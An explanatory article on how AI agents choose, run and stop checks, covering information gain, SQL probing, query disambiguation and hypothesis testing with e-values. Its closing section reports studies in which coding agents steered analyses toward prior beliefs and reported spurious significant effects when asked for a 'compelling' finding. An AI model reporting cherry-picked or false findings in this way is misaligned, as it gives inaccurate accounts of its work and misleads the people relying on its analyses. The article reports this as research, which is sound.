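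In both tasks, the environment could also supply the right answer. A file has one correct separator, and one test finds it. But the old report can only make one reading of "late" more likely, so the system would also need to estimate how far to trust the report.

### Choosing among several checks

Often the question is which check to make first. One standard measure is *expected information gain*, the average amount by which a check should reduce the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, used it for yes/no questions whose answers might be wrong. If $p$ is the probability that the true answer is yes and $\varepsilon$ the probability of receiving the wrong answer, then

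$$\mathrm{EIG} = H_b\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p\big) - H_b(\varepsilon),$$

where $H_b(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ is the entropy of a yes/no outcome in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about which answer will arrive. The second is the part of it that comes from errors, from which the agent learns nothing. The gain is largest when yes and no are equally likely, and zero when the agent already knows the answer.

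A check also has zero gain if its result would be the same under every reading, as with the three sample orders that Tian and Zhang's agent fetched.

Grand and colleagues tested the measure in a version of the game Battleship. A "captain" looks for hidden ships on a 64-square board, with at most 15 yes/no questions and 40 shots, and a "spotter" who sees the whole board answers the questions. The method translates each candidate question into a short program and runs it on many sampled boards that fit the evidence so far. $p$ is the share of these boards for which the program returns "yes", and the captain asks the question with the highest expected gain.

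Without this help, 18.5% of the questions from Llama-4-Scout and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o, two older models, had zero expected gain. Choosing each question from up to ten candidates cut these shares to 0.2% and 1.2%. But the models still fired at poor squares despite having better evidence, and their targeting scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03. When the method also computed the best shot and determined when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782.

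Under a one-step lookahead rule, the captain asks a question if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, is higher than the best chance of a hit now. Without the rule, the weaker models used nearly all 15 questions, often at the start. People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions and saved some for later.

Information gain and the value of information can also rank two checks differently. Suppose the system can make only one check, either opening the old report or reading a line of company code that shows for certain whether A is right but doesn't separate B from C. Reading the code has the higher expected information gain, at 1 bit compared with about 0.94 bits for the report. But it leads to a right answer with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, compared with 0.9 for the report. Expected information gain is a reasonable way to discard useless checks, but the final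 choice should depend on the answer each check would lead to.

Looking one step ahead can undervalue checks that are worth more together than separately. In Howard's bidding example, knowing the company's cost is worth 1/96 and knowing the rival's bid is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96, which is more than the sum. Similarly, a glossary that defines "late" as "in breach of standard 2" may be useless without the file that describes standard 2, so an agent that values each file alone would open neither.

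Probabilities are also easier to estimate in Battleship than in office work. The rules define every possible board, so a program can sample boards. For the word "late", the system has to come up with the list of possible meanings itself.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent can also check too much. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a simple classifier uses the model's internal activity, before the model writes anything, to predict whether the task needs a tool. The system then begins the model's reply with a sentence that steers it towards or away from a tool call. This removed 38% of the calls and reduced accuracy by 1.7%, so many of the calls had added little. The benchmark deliberately varies the need for tools, so the share of wasted calls may differ in ordinary work.

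Wu and colleagues trained similar classifiers, which generally predicted whether a model needed help better than the model's own statements did. But the classifiers didn't reliably predict whether the tool would help. An agent may be right that it doesn't know what "late" means and still not know whether the old report will settle it.

Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, studied agents that keep looking after they have found the answer. After each step in answering a question, the agents updated a list of confirmed facts, ranked hypotheses and open questions. On 405 questions that each needed four linked facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran out of its 20 turns in 24.7% of cases. In 92% of those, the right answer was already in the record of the run. Liu's explanation is that ranking hypotheses by confidence doesn't define how much evidence is enough.

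The remedy was a message telling the agent to answer from what it had, provided that it had confirmed at least two facts. Liu varied when the message came:

| Message sent at | Right answers overall | Ran out of turns | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 6 | 48.1% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| Turn 10 | 52.8% | 4.2% | 55.2% |
| Turn 14 | 53.1% | 11.1% | 58.9% |
| Never | 49.1% | 24.7% | 64.6% |

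Sending the message at turn 14 worked best, but its lead over turn 10 was about one question out of 405, and Liu tuned the setting on the same benchmarks. At turn 14, the message cut the share of runs without an answer by 13.6 percentage points but raised the share of right answers by only 4.0 points. Evidently, the agent couldn't always pick out the right answer even when it was in the record. The message also helped little without good notes, raising accuracy only from 42.0% to 42.2% for an agent without the structured lists.

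Waiting until the agent had no open questions lost about four points, because each new fact tended to raise another question. A turn limit avoids this but doesn't account for what the next check could contribute. Where the probabilities are available, the value of information gives a more exact test. Once the old report has shown 12% and raised the probability of A to 0.95, even a perfect second check could add only 0.05. That check would be worthwhile only if the answer kept more than 95% of its value during the extra wait, compared with 56% for opening the report.

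### When mistakes are expensive

These thresholds treat a wrong answer as worth zero, the same as no answer. That may be fair for a figure that the user can correct in a minute, but not if the user has asked the system to refund every customer whose order was late. Let a correct set of refunds be worth 1, a wrong set cost $L$, and doing nothing be worth 0. The system should then act on a reading only if its probability exceeds

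$$\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With $L = 9$, that threshold is 0.9, and A's prior of 0.5 is far below it. If the old report gives 12%, A reaches 0.95 and the system can go ahead. If it gives 18%, B reaches only 0.89, and if it gives 9.5%, C reaches only 0.82. In those two cases the system should run another check or ask the user, even though the same evidence would be enough for a written answer.

Higher stakes don't always make a particular check more valuable. If the system had to send refunds on one reading or another, opening the report would gain $0.4(1+L)$, which is 4.0 for $L = 9$ and keeps growing with $L$. But a system that is free to wait gains only if the check might justify acting. With $L = 20$, the threshold for acting is 0.952, and the report can't raise the probability of any reading above 0.947, so opening it is pointless unless the system can combine it with stronger evidence. *Value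 of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also describes an agent that considers the stakes, instead of using a fixed confidence threshold, when deciding whether to question a user.

Irreversible actions usually have a large $L$, because nobody can undo the mistake after noticing it. The system can sometimes reduce $L$ more easily than it can raise its confidence. For example, it could prepare the list of refunds, state which definition of "late" it used, and leave the payment for the user to approve.

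## Running the check with queries and programs

An AI system usually checks available data by writing a database query or a short program, running it and reading the output. Much of this technique comes from work in 2022 on preventing language models from making arithmetic mistakes.

### Letting the computer calculate

At that time, researchers usually had models solve long problems with *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning as text and does every calculation itself. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, point out that a model that does each addition correctly 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of completing 50 additions without an error. They had the model write a Python program instead, and an interpreter, the software that runs such programs, computed the answer.

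*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) proposed nearly the same method at about the same time. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The model writes one line of code that multiplies the number of bagels by the price and another that subtracts the result from 23, and Python does both calculations. To make the arithmetic harder, Gao and colleagues took GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. OpenAI's Codex model solved 61.2% of the altered problems by writing programs and 23.1% by chain of thought. On the original problems, it solved 72.0% with programs and 65.6% with chain of thought. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's written reasoning was nearly identical for small and large numbers, so most of the extra failures came from the arithmetic.

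Running a program does not help if the program describes the wrong calculation. Another PAL example asks how many vegetables there are in a list that also includes chairs and fridges. The program has to name the items that are vegetables, and Python then adds up the quantities. If the model included a fridge among the vegetables, Python would add it to the total.

Chen and colleagues looked at 198 wrong answers to questions about tables and text in financial reports. In 47% of them the program used a wrong value, in 33% it used the wrong steps, and in 15% it did both. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. These categories don't show whether a wrong value came from misreading the question or the table. But once Python does the arithmetic, almost all the remaining errors are in deciding what to calculate.

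PAL ran each program once, after the model had finished writing. Newer models can run code, read the result and then decide what to run next. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open Chinese model, includes a prompt that tells the model to start running Python early in its reasoning and allows up to 20 runs.

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) compared models that reason by running code. The stronger models more often checked intermediate results and abandoned failed attempts. Adding examples of this behaviour to the training data improved two of three models and made the third worse. The training gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, which works for problems with a single known answer. It teaches a model to check its calculations, but not necessarily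 whether it understood what the user meant.

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces the path from PAL to today's coding agents, which use programs to act and keep records as well as to calculate. The paper lists one problem as still open: verifying the meaning of code, beyond whether it runs.

### Three checks on the late orders

An agent with the orders table can look at how the table stores its values, search for evidence of how the company uses the word "late", or compute the answer under every reading. This query does the first of these for the status field:

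```sql
SELECT status, COUNT(*)
FROM orders
GROUP BY status;
```

The result includes the value LATE, in capitals, with a count of 95. An agent that had guessed "late" in lower case would have found no such orders in many databases, and no error message would have appeared. The agent should also check dates and empty fields, because mistakes with these don't produce an error message either. If the table stores dates as text with the day first, a database compares them character by character. It then places 03/02/2023 (3 February) before 10/01/2023 (10 January), so an order that shipped in February against a January deadline counts as on time. In SQL, a comparison with an empty value is never true, so a parcel that never arrived would not count as delivered late.

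To find out how the company uses the word, the agent can search its saved queries, which many databases keep as *views*:

```sql
SELECT table_name, view_definition
FROM information_schema.views
WHERE table_name LIKE '%late%';
```

Suppose this finds a view named `late_orders_monthly`, which selects orders that shipped after the required date. That supports reading A, as does the 12% in the old report. But if somebody made the old report from this view, the two count as one piece of evidence. An agent that compares enough old figures will also find a match by chance.

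The agent can compute all three readings in a single query:

```sql
SELECT
  COUNT(CASE WHEN ship_date > required_date THEN 1 END) AS shipped_late,
  COUNT(CASE WHEN delivered_date > promised_date THEN 1 END) AS delivered_late,
  COUNT(CASE WHEN status = 'LATE' THEN 1 END) AS marked_late
FROM orders;
```

The query returns 120, 180 and 95. These numbers show whether the choice of reading affects the answer, though they aren't evidence of which reading the user meant. If the manager asks whether the company stayed within a contract's limit on late orders, the answer is yes under every reading when the limit is 25%, but it depends on whether "late" refers to delivery when the limit is 15%.

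A sensible agent would look at the stored values first, because a mistake there would undermine the other two checks. It would then compute the three counts. It would search for the company's own usage only if the difference between the counts would change the answer.

### Exploring the database before writing the query

PV-SQL, the method in which Tian and Zhang's agent settled on a meaning of "late" after looking at three orders, combines exploratory queries with an automatic checklist. It works in four steps:

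1. The model reads the question, any hints that come with it and the list of tables and columns. It then either writes a small exploratory query, called a probe, or decides that it has enough information.
2. After each probe, the model adds what it has learned to its notes. On average it uses 2.65 of the five probes it may run.
3. Fixed rules scan the question for words that call for particular SQL commands. "Unique" requires a command that removes or groups duplicates, and "top 3" requires sorting and a limit of three rows.
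4. The model writes the final query. Software checks the syntax, runs the query and compares it with the checklist. If anything fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to five times.

In the worked example, a user asks for the top three product categories by percentage of California orders "shipped late in 2023". The model's first query leaves out the limit of three and the year. The checklist catches both omissions, and the repaired query passes every test.

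But the repaired query applies the year to the order date, so it excludes an order placed in December 2022 that shipped late, in January 2023. The user may well have wanted to include that order. The checklist required only that "2023" appear somewhere in the query, and it had no rule for "late".

With GPT-4o, PV-SQL raised accuracy on the BIRD benchmark from 52.2% to 65.1%. Misreadings of the database made up 41.3% of the errors, but removing the probes lowered accuracy by only about three points, to 62.1%. Removing the repairs instead lowered it to 61.8%. Most of the improvement must come from what both reduced versions share, such as the list of requirements in the prompt, or from errors that probes and repairs can each prevent on their own. Tian and Zhang didn't test a version with neither probes nor repairs.

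The first few probes did most of the work:

| Maximum number of probes | Accuracy on BIRD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.13% |
| 1 | 63.30% |
| 2 | 64.47% |
| 3 | 64.86% |
| 5 | 65.12% |
| 7 | 65.19% |

The probes also raised accuracy from 60.6% to 63.8% on a smaller version of BIRD that contains only unambiguous questions. That gain is about as large as the one on the full benchmark, which suggests that the probes mainly correct mistakes about the data and do little to resolve ambiguous questions.

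Tian and Zhang also tried replacing the fixed rules with a language model that extracted the requirements and reviewed the query. Accuracy fell to 59.1%, lower than with no repairs. A model reviewing its own work can easily miss a mistake, and it can also "correct" a query that was right.

### Going back on an early assumption

Repairs rarely help when the mistake is an assumption that the agent never reconsiders. In *ACTS-SQL*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wanted products whose descriptions contained the word "Electronics". The model treated this as a request for text that matched the word exactly. Its later repairs ignored capitalization, removed stray spaces and tried a stricter pattern, but they all still required an exact match.

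Their system lists possible readings of a request and keeps them as separate branches. A central agent follows the most plausible branch, judges the resulting query and goes back to another branch if the query seems wrong. On real user requests to a log-analysis service run by ByteDance, the system raised GPT-5's accuracy from 36.77% to 53.61%, which still left nearly half the answers wrong. The gain comes from the whole system, including its tool for repairing syntax errors, so it doesn't show how much the list of readings contributed.

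*FlexSQL* (Pham, He and colleagues, 2026) also lets an agent return to an earlier stage. The agent can list tables, look up the values in a column, search for a word and run SQL or Python at any point. If its program fails because it chose the wrong tables, it can revise the plan as well as the code.

In the paper's main example, a user wants a list of the materials science patents filed in the first quarter of 2014, with the number of earlier patents each one cites. The database has 48 tables, and no table or column name contains "materials science". The agent reads the values stored in a table of technology classes and finds that the codes MS-01 to MS-09 cover the field. Another system missed this table and returned every patent from that quarter.

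The phrase "earlier patents" raises a different problem, because the database has separate tables for domestic citations, foreign references and pending applications. The agent writes one plan that uses only the domestic citations, another that adds the foreign references and a third that uses all three tables. It runs all the plans and answers with the result that the most plans agree on. Stored values are good evidence about which codes stand for materials science, but this vote is much weaker evidence about which citations the user wanted, because all the plans come from the same model and may share its default reading of the phrase.

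Pham and colleagues tested the method on Spider2-Snow, a set of 544 questions about large business databases. They had the agent, running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, produce eight answers to each question and took the most common one. That answer was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the better of two rival methods with the same model. At least one of the eight answers was right for 78.7% of the questions, so for about 19% of them the agent found a right answer but a different one was selected. Some of those unselected answers may have been right only by luck, but the gap is large enough to show that finding a good reading of a question and choosing it are separate problems.

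On a smaller set of 135 questions, Pham and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Most common answer was right | At least one of eight was right |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| SQL only, without Python | 52.6% | 68.9% |
| No instruction to vary the plans | 55.6% | 83.7% |
| No return to the planning stage | 61.5% | 80.0% |

Telling the agent to vary its plans improved the vote's score by almost nine points, though it did not make a correct answer more likely to appear among the eight answers. Removing Python lowered performance the most, so much of the system's advantage comes from carrying out calculations rather than interpreting questions. The benchmark also lists several acceptable answers for some questions, and a system gets credit for any of them, even if a particular user would have wanted a different one.

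FlexSQL's tools also helped a general coding agent, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only a tool for running queries, it answered 57.7% of the Spider2-Snow questions correctly. With FlexSQL's tools and instructions, it answered 66.0% correctly, and the average time per question rose from 217 to 289 seconds. The plain version could already look up stored values with its own queries, so the improvement suggests that agents don't explore enough unless prompted to.

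### Keeping only the readings that the documents can answer

Similar methods exist for systems that search documents. Someone who asks a company's search system "What is HP?" could mean Hewlett-Packard, horsepower or Harry Potter. Earlier methods such as *Diversify-verify-adapt* (2024) have a model list possible interpretations from its general knowledge, search for each one and discard the useless passages. In a sample of 50 poor results from *Diversify-verify-adapt*, 22 involved a search failure, caused either by wrong interpretations or by the search software itself.

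In *Agentic Verification for Ambiguous Query Disambiguation*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reverse the order. Their method, VERDICT, first searches the documents once with a broadened version of the question and collects 20 passages. A model then reads each passage separately and writes a specific version of the question that the passage can answer, together with the answer. If the passage can't answer any version, the model returns nothing. For instance, a passage about Hewlett-Packard's printers is relevant to "What is HP?" but doesn't answer it, so the model returns nothing for that passage. VERDICT then groups similar question-and-answer pairs and keeps the most central pair from each group.

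If the company's files never mention Harry Potter, the method never produces that reading. It also needs only one search, whereas the older approach needs one for every reading. The model can process all the passages in parallel.

Lee and colleagues tested VERDICT on 948 ambiguous questions from ASQA, a benchmark in which people wrote out the readings of each question. These are the results with GPT-4o:

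| Method | Generated readings that the passages could answer | Human-written readings that the method found |
|---|---|---|
| List readings from general knowledge | 51.4% | 45.4% |
| List readings, then discard | 72.3% | 25.6% |
| VERDICT | 92.8% | 37.4% |

VERDICT did better on both measures than listing readings and discarding some afterwards, but it found fewer of the human-written readings than the plain list, which had no filter. Only about 65% of the human-written readings passed the test of being answerable from the passages. People had considered the rest reasonable, but the search results did not cover them. Lee and colleagues' preferred score leaves such readings out, so missing them does not lower a method's score. This is reasonable for judging whether the documents support an answer, but less suitable for judging whether the system understood the question.

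### When an answerable reading is the wrong one

If the late-orders table had no delivery dates, no query could compute reading B, and a system that kept only answerable readings would report 120 or 95. The definition in *ABISS* would also exclude B, because it covers only readings that a query on the database can answer. But a manager who is thinking of changing carriers would still be asking about delivery, so the useful reply would be that the table can't show how many orders arrived late.

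The filter has some merit, because people mostly ask about things they expect the data to contain. Someone searching a computer manufacturer's files for "HP" is probably not looking for Harry Potter. A topic's absence from the data is therefore evidence about what the user means, though it is rarely conclusive. The evidence is stronger if the user knows the data well. If the priors are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and users are half as likely to ask about delivery when the table has no delivery dates, the probability of B falls to about 0.18, whereas a filter that removes B sets it to zero.

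The fact that a query runs is even weaker evidence, because the queries for all three readings run on the original table. Search agents have the same difficulty. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes tests with DiscoBench, a benchmark of ambiguous questions that take several linked searches to answer. An agent that picks the wrong person or thing early on can keep making well-formed searches and never reach the right one. In these tests, repeated searching often gave worse results than guessing.

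Lee and colleagues' practical example avoids part of the problem by leaving the choice to the user. When someone types only "rental cars" into a system that searches insurance documents, the system replies that the request is too vague and suggests more specific questions that the documents can answer. A user who wanted something else can see that it isn't on the list.

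## Testing a hypothesis so that it can fail

A query can return rows that fit a guess and still miss most of the ways the guess could be wrong. Suppose an agent guesses that the company's software marks an order LATE whenever it ships after the required date. The agent lists ten orders marked LATE, sees that all ten shipped after the required date, and treats the rule as confirmed. But it could have seen the same ten rows if the software marked only orders that shipped more than two days late, or only late orders that customers complained about. A better check is to search for late shipments without the mark. The table has 120 late shipments and only 95 orders marked LATE, so at least 25 late shipments have no mark, and the guess is wrong.

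Looking for evidence that would refute a hypothesis is called *falsification*, an idea associated with the philosopher Karl Popper. It has influenced the design of scientific-discovery agents, which propose hypotheses and test them on data. An agent that runs enough tests will get some favourable results by luck, a problem that doesn't arise with a single lookup.

### How language models choose their tests

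In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. The rule was only that the numbers increase. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 would hear "yes" both times, but trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake. Six people gave the right rule at their first attempt. On average they had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their own guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first answer was wrong.

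In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar puzzles to language models in eleven set-ups, counting a model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. Each set-up played 80 games, with 45 turns per game to find the rule. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every set-up proposed more triples that fitted its guess than contradicted it, and those that tried more contradicting triples generally solved more puzzles.

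That correlation doesn't show that the choice of tests explains the results. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of contradicting to fitting triples fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A fitting test can also refute a guess if the true rule is narrower than the guess, as the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. The LATE mark is such a case. The agent could have picked orders that shipped late, which should have the mark under its rule, and found some without it. Fitting tests work poorly in Wason's puzzle because its hidden rule is so broad.

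Jhaveri and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the instructions in two ways, both borrowed from studies of people. They told the model either to pick a property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property, or to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Average success across the six set-ups with reasoning rose from 42% to 56%. Without reasoning the results were mixed, and looking for two rules cut Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 10%.

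Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on the tests the models had proposed under the first instruction. The trained models did about as well without the instruction as they had with it. Some of the improvement carried over to a different puzzle, the Blicket test, though prompting for opposites worked better there.

The Blicket test, which comes from research on children, uses a machine that lights up when certain objects, called Blickets, are on it. Under an "or" rule any one Blicket is enough, and under an "and" rule all of them must be on the machine. Four objects allow 32 possible combinations of Blickets and rule, and eight allow 512. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), language models could add or remove one object at a time for up to 32 steps before naming the Blickets. A simple program that always chose the most informative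 step solved every game under both rules. The language models did worse with eight objects than with four and worse under "and" rules than "or" rules, and some at times explored less efficiently than a program that moved objects at random.

Poor exploration explained only some of the errors. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the ideal program's observations, accuracy under "and" rules rose, but most models still made mistakes. They seemed biased towards "or" explanations, as human adults are, whereas four-year-olds readily accept an "and" rule when the evidence supports one. The researchers corrected this by having the model list many distinct hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose steps that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses listed, the accuracy gap between the two rules disappeared.

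Stronger models have less of this bias. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 solved 22 of 24 four-object games under "and" rules and all 24 under "or" rules. The older DeepSeek-reasoner solved 8 of 24 under "and" rules and all 24 under "or" rules, while human adults solved 34 of 51 and 48 of 51. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so current systems probably handle puzzles this small well. Real tasks are harder in one respect, because the possible explanations aren't limited to 32 as they are in these games.

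### Adding up evidence from several tests

Even a well-chosen test can support a false hypothesis by chance. If an agent runs five independent tests of a false hypothesis, each with a 10% chance of a false positive, there is a 41% chance that at least one will support it.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER to control that rate. A user gives it a hypothesis in plain language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use as a signal). The statement is too general to test directly, so POPPER tests consequences of the *null hypothesis*, that the gene has no such effect. If the null hypothesis is true, the gene's activity should not rise and fall with the activity of other genes involved in interleukin-2 production.

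A design agent proposes one consequence at a time. It sees the names of the tables and columns, short descriptions of them, and the results of earlier tests, but not the data, so it can't choose a test based on which numbers already look promising. It checks whether its proposed test is new, whether the data allow it and whether it follows from the null hypothesis.

Another model, the relevance checker, scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the null hypothesis implies the proposed consequence, and discards the proposal if the score is too low. Without this check, POPPER might refute an unrelated claim and count that as support for the user's hypothesis. An execution agent writes and runs the Python code for the remaining tests. Each test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

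POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) describes how an e-value can be interpreted as the score in a bet. A bettor stakes $1 against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair if it is true. If it is true, the bettor ends up with no more than $1 on average, so ending up with $20 (an e-value of 20) is evidence that the null hypothesis is false.

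The bettor can stake the proceeds of the first bet on the second, which is why e-values from successive tests multiply. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the two e-values and $D_1$ the data from the first test. If the second bet is fair given everything the first one revealed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[e_1 e_2] = \mathbb{E}\big[e_1\,\mathbb{E}[e_2 \mid D_1]\big] \le \mathbb{E}[e_1] \le 1.$$

The product is therefore an e-value too, and the same argument covers a third test and any that follow.

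POPPER declares the hypothesis supported once the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate the user will accept. For $\alpha = 0.1$ the threshold is 10. Suppose the null hypothesis were true and the product still had a 15% chance of reaching 10 at some point. A bettor who always stopped there would hold at least $10 in 15% of cases, and those cases alone would bring the average to $1.50. But no stopping rule can raise the average in a fair game above the original $1, so the chance can't exceed 10%. In general,

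$$\Pr(\text{the product ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

This result is *Ville's inequality*, which *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) covers in its background on e-values. The bound holds however many tests the agent runs, so the agent can look at each result before deciding whether to continue.

The conversion formula is $e = \kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 1/2$ it becomes $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which reproduces the published figures for ZAP70:

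| Question tested | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gene's protein physically interact with others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity go with that of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that affect the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare variants of the gene go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

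Three of the four tests produced a p-value. The published product is right only if POPPER counted the missing p-value as 1, which halves the product. After the last test, the product is above 10, so POPPER stops.

The first test found nothing and shrank the product, so the later evidence had to make up for it. Any p-value above 0.25 has this effect. The freedom to continue testing also makes the standard for a single test stricter. One test alone reaches the threshold of 10 only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less, whereas a single conventional test with the same false-positive rate requires only 0.1 or less.

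### How well POPPER worked

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on two collections. DiscoveryBench supplied 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and biology. TargetVal concerns which genes regulate two immune signals, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma, and has 22 tables with about 85 million records. The researchers shuffled the columns of the data to create cases with no real effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played all the roles. Each hypothesis got at most three tests on DiscoveryBench and five on TargetVal. The target false-positive rate was 10%. *Power* is the share of true hypotheses that the system supported.

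| Method | False positives: DiscoveryBench | False positives: interleukin-2 | Power: DiscoveryBench | Power: interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| POPPER with a standard way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| General coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |

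On the interferon-gamma task, POPPER had 8.5% false positives and 59.1% power. The versions with higher power on interleukin-2 also supported far more false hypotheses. Removing the relevance checker had a much larger effect there than on DiscoveryBench, perhaps because 22 biological tables offer many ways to find a real pattern unrelated to the question.

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also did the interleukin-2 tasks. Their false-positive rate and power didn't differ significantly from POPPER's, but a sample of nine is too small to detect anything but a large difference. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

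The mathematics guarantees the error rate only if the models propose consequences that follow from the null hypothesis and produce p-values that are valid given what the agent has already seen. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, the false positive rate on the interleukin-2 task reached 78%. Huang and colleagues attributed 35.9% of POPPER's failures to misinterpreted p-values, 28.1% to ineffective tests and 17.2% to tests that did not follow from the null hypothesis. The relevance checker was also somewhat lenient, rating 85% of 90 sampled proposals as strongly implied, while human raters passed 77%.

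POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the user's hypothesis. If a run never reaches the threshold, the user's hypothesis is unsupported but not refuted. This happened to about 36% of the true hypotheses on DiscoveryBench.

### Searching for results that change the model's mind

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) starts with only a dataset and generates its own hypotheses, whereas POPPER needs somebody to supply one. It looks for results with high *Bayesian surprise*, which greatly change the probability the model assigns to a hypothesis.

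To measure belief, the system asks the model the same true-or-false question many times, first with only the hypothesis and then with the test result as well. Suppose it asks ten times in each round, and the model answers "true" eight times in the first and once in the second. AutoDiscovery represents the first belief with the distribution Beta(9, 3), whose average is 0.75. It then adds the new answers to the old ones, which gives Beta(10, 12), with an average of about 0.45. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another, and here it is about 2.4. The search counts the result as surprising because the average has crossed 0.5.

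The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, and each new one builds on the results along its branch. To choose where to continue, it gives each branch the score

$$\frac{\text{surprising results in the branch}}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to the branch, $N_{\text{parent}}$ the number to the branch it grew from, and $C$ a constant. The first term favours branches that have already produced surprises, and the second favours those the system has rarely tried.

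With GPT-4o and 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, this search found 5% to 29% more surprising results than the alternatives. People with master's degrees or doctorates in technical fields agreed that 67% of its surprising results were surprising. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model labeled surprising when asked directly, the share was 11%. Comparing the model's answers before and after the evidence therefore works better than asking it directly. More of the surprising results contradicted hypotheses the model had rated likely than supported ones it had rated unlikely, so the search was good at finding the model's mistakes.

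But surprise is a risky goal because flukes are surprising too. If the system tested 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5% level, about 25 would look significant. The surprise measure doesn't account for how many hypotheses the system has tried. Two annotators judged about 98% of a sample of AutoDiscovery's experiments valid and correctly coded, but a valid experiment can still produce a fluke. Surprise also differs from the value of information, since a result can change the model's estimate without bearing on anything the user wants to know.

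### Many analyses of one dataset

An agent can manufacture support for a guess without making an error. In Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same data and question but different prior beliefs. In one case, agents with either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration outlook analysed whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. The two groups' results were nearly the same in the first round, diverged as the agents chose which models to try next, and diverged further when they chose which one to report.

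The groups still disagreed after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration was unrelated to people's attitudes. Reviewing the final reports would not have exposed the problem. Across four research questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses. In a sample of 40, there were 31 analyses in which most human reviewers found no major error. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

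Newer models may resist this particular influence. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reproduced the immigration result with Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. However, newer models still reported false findings in response to a more ordinary request. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial with 2,000 participants of an employment programme that had no effect on anything, then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant effect 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

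The number of options explains much of this. The data had nine outcomes, each measured at two times. If those 18 results were independent, at least one would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance 60% of the time, before the agent had tried any subgroup or alternative model.

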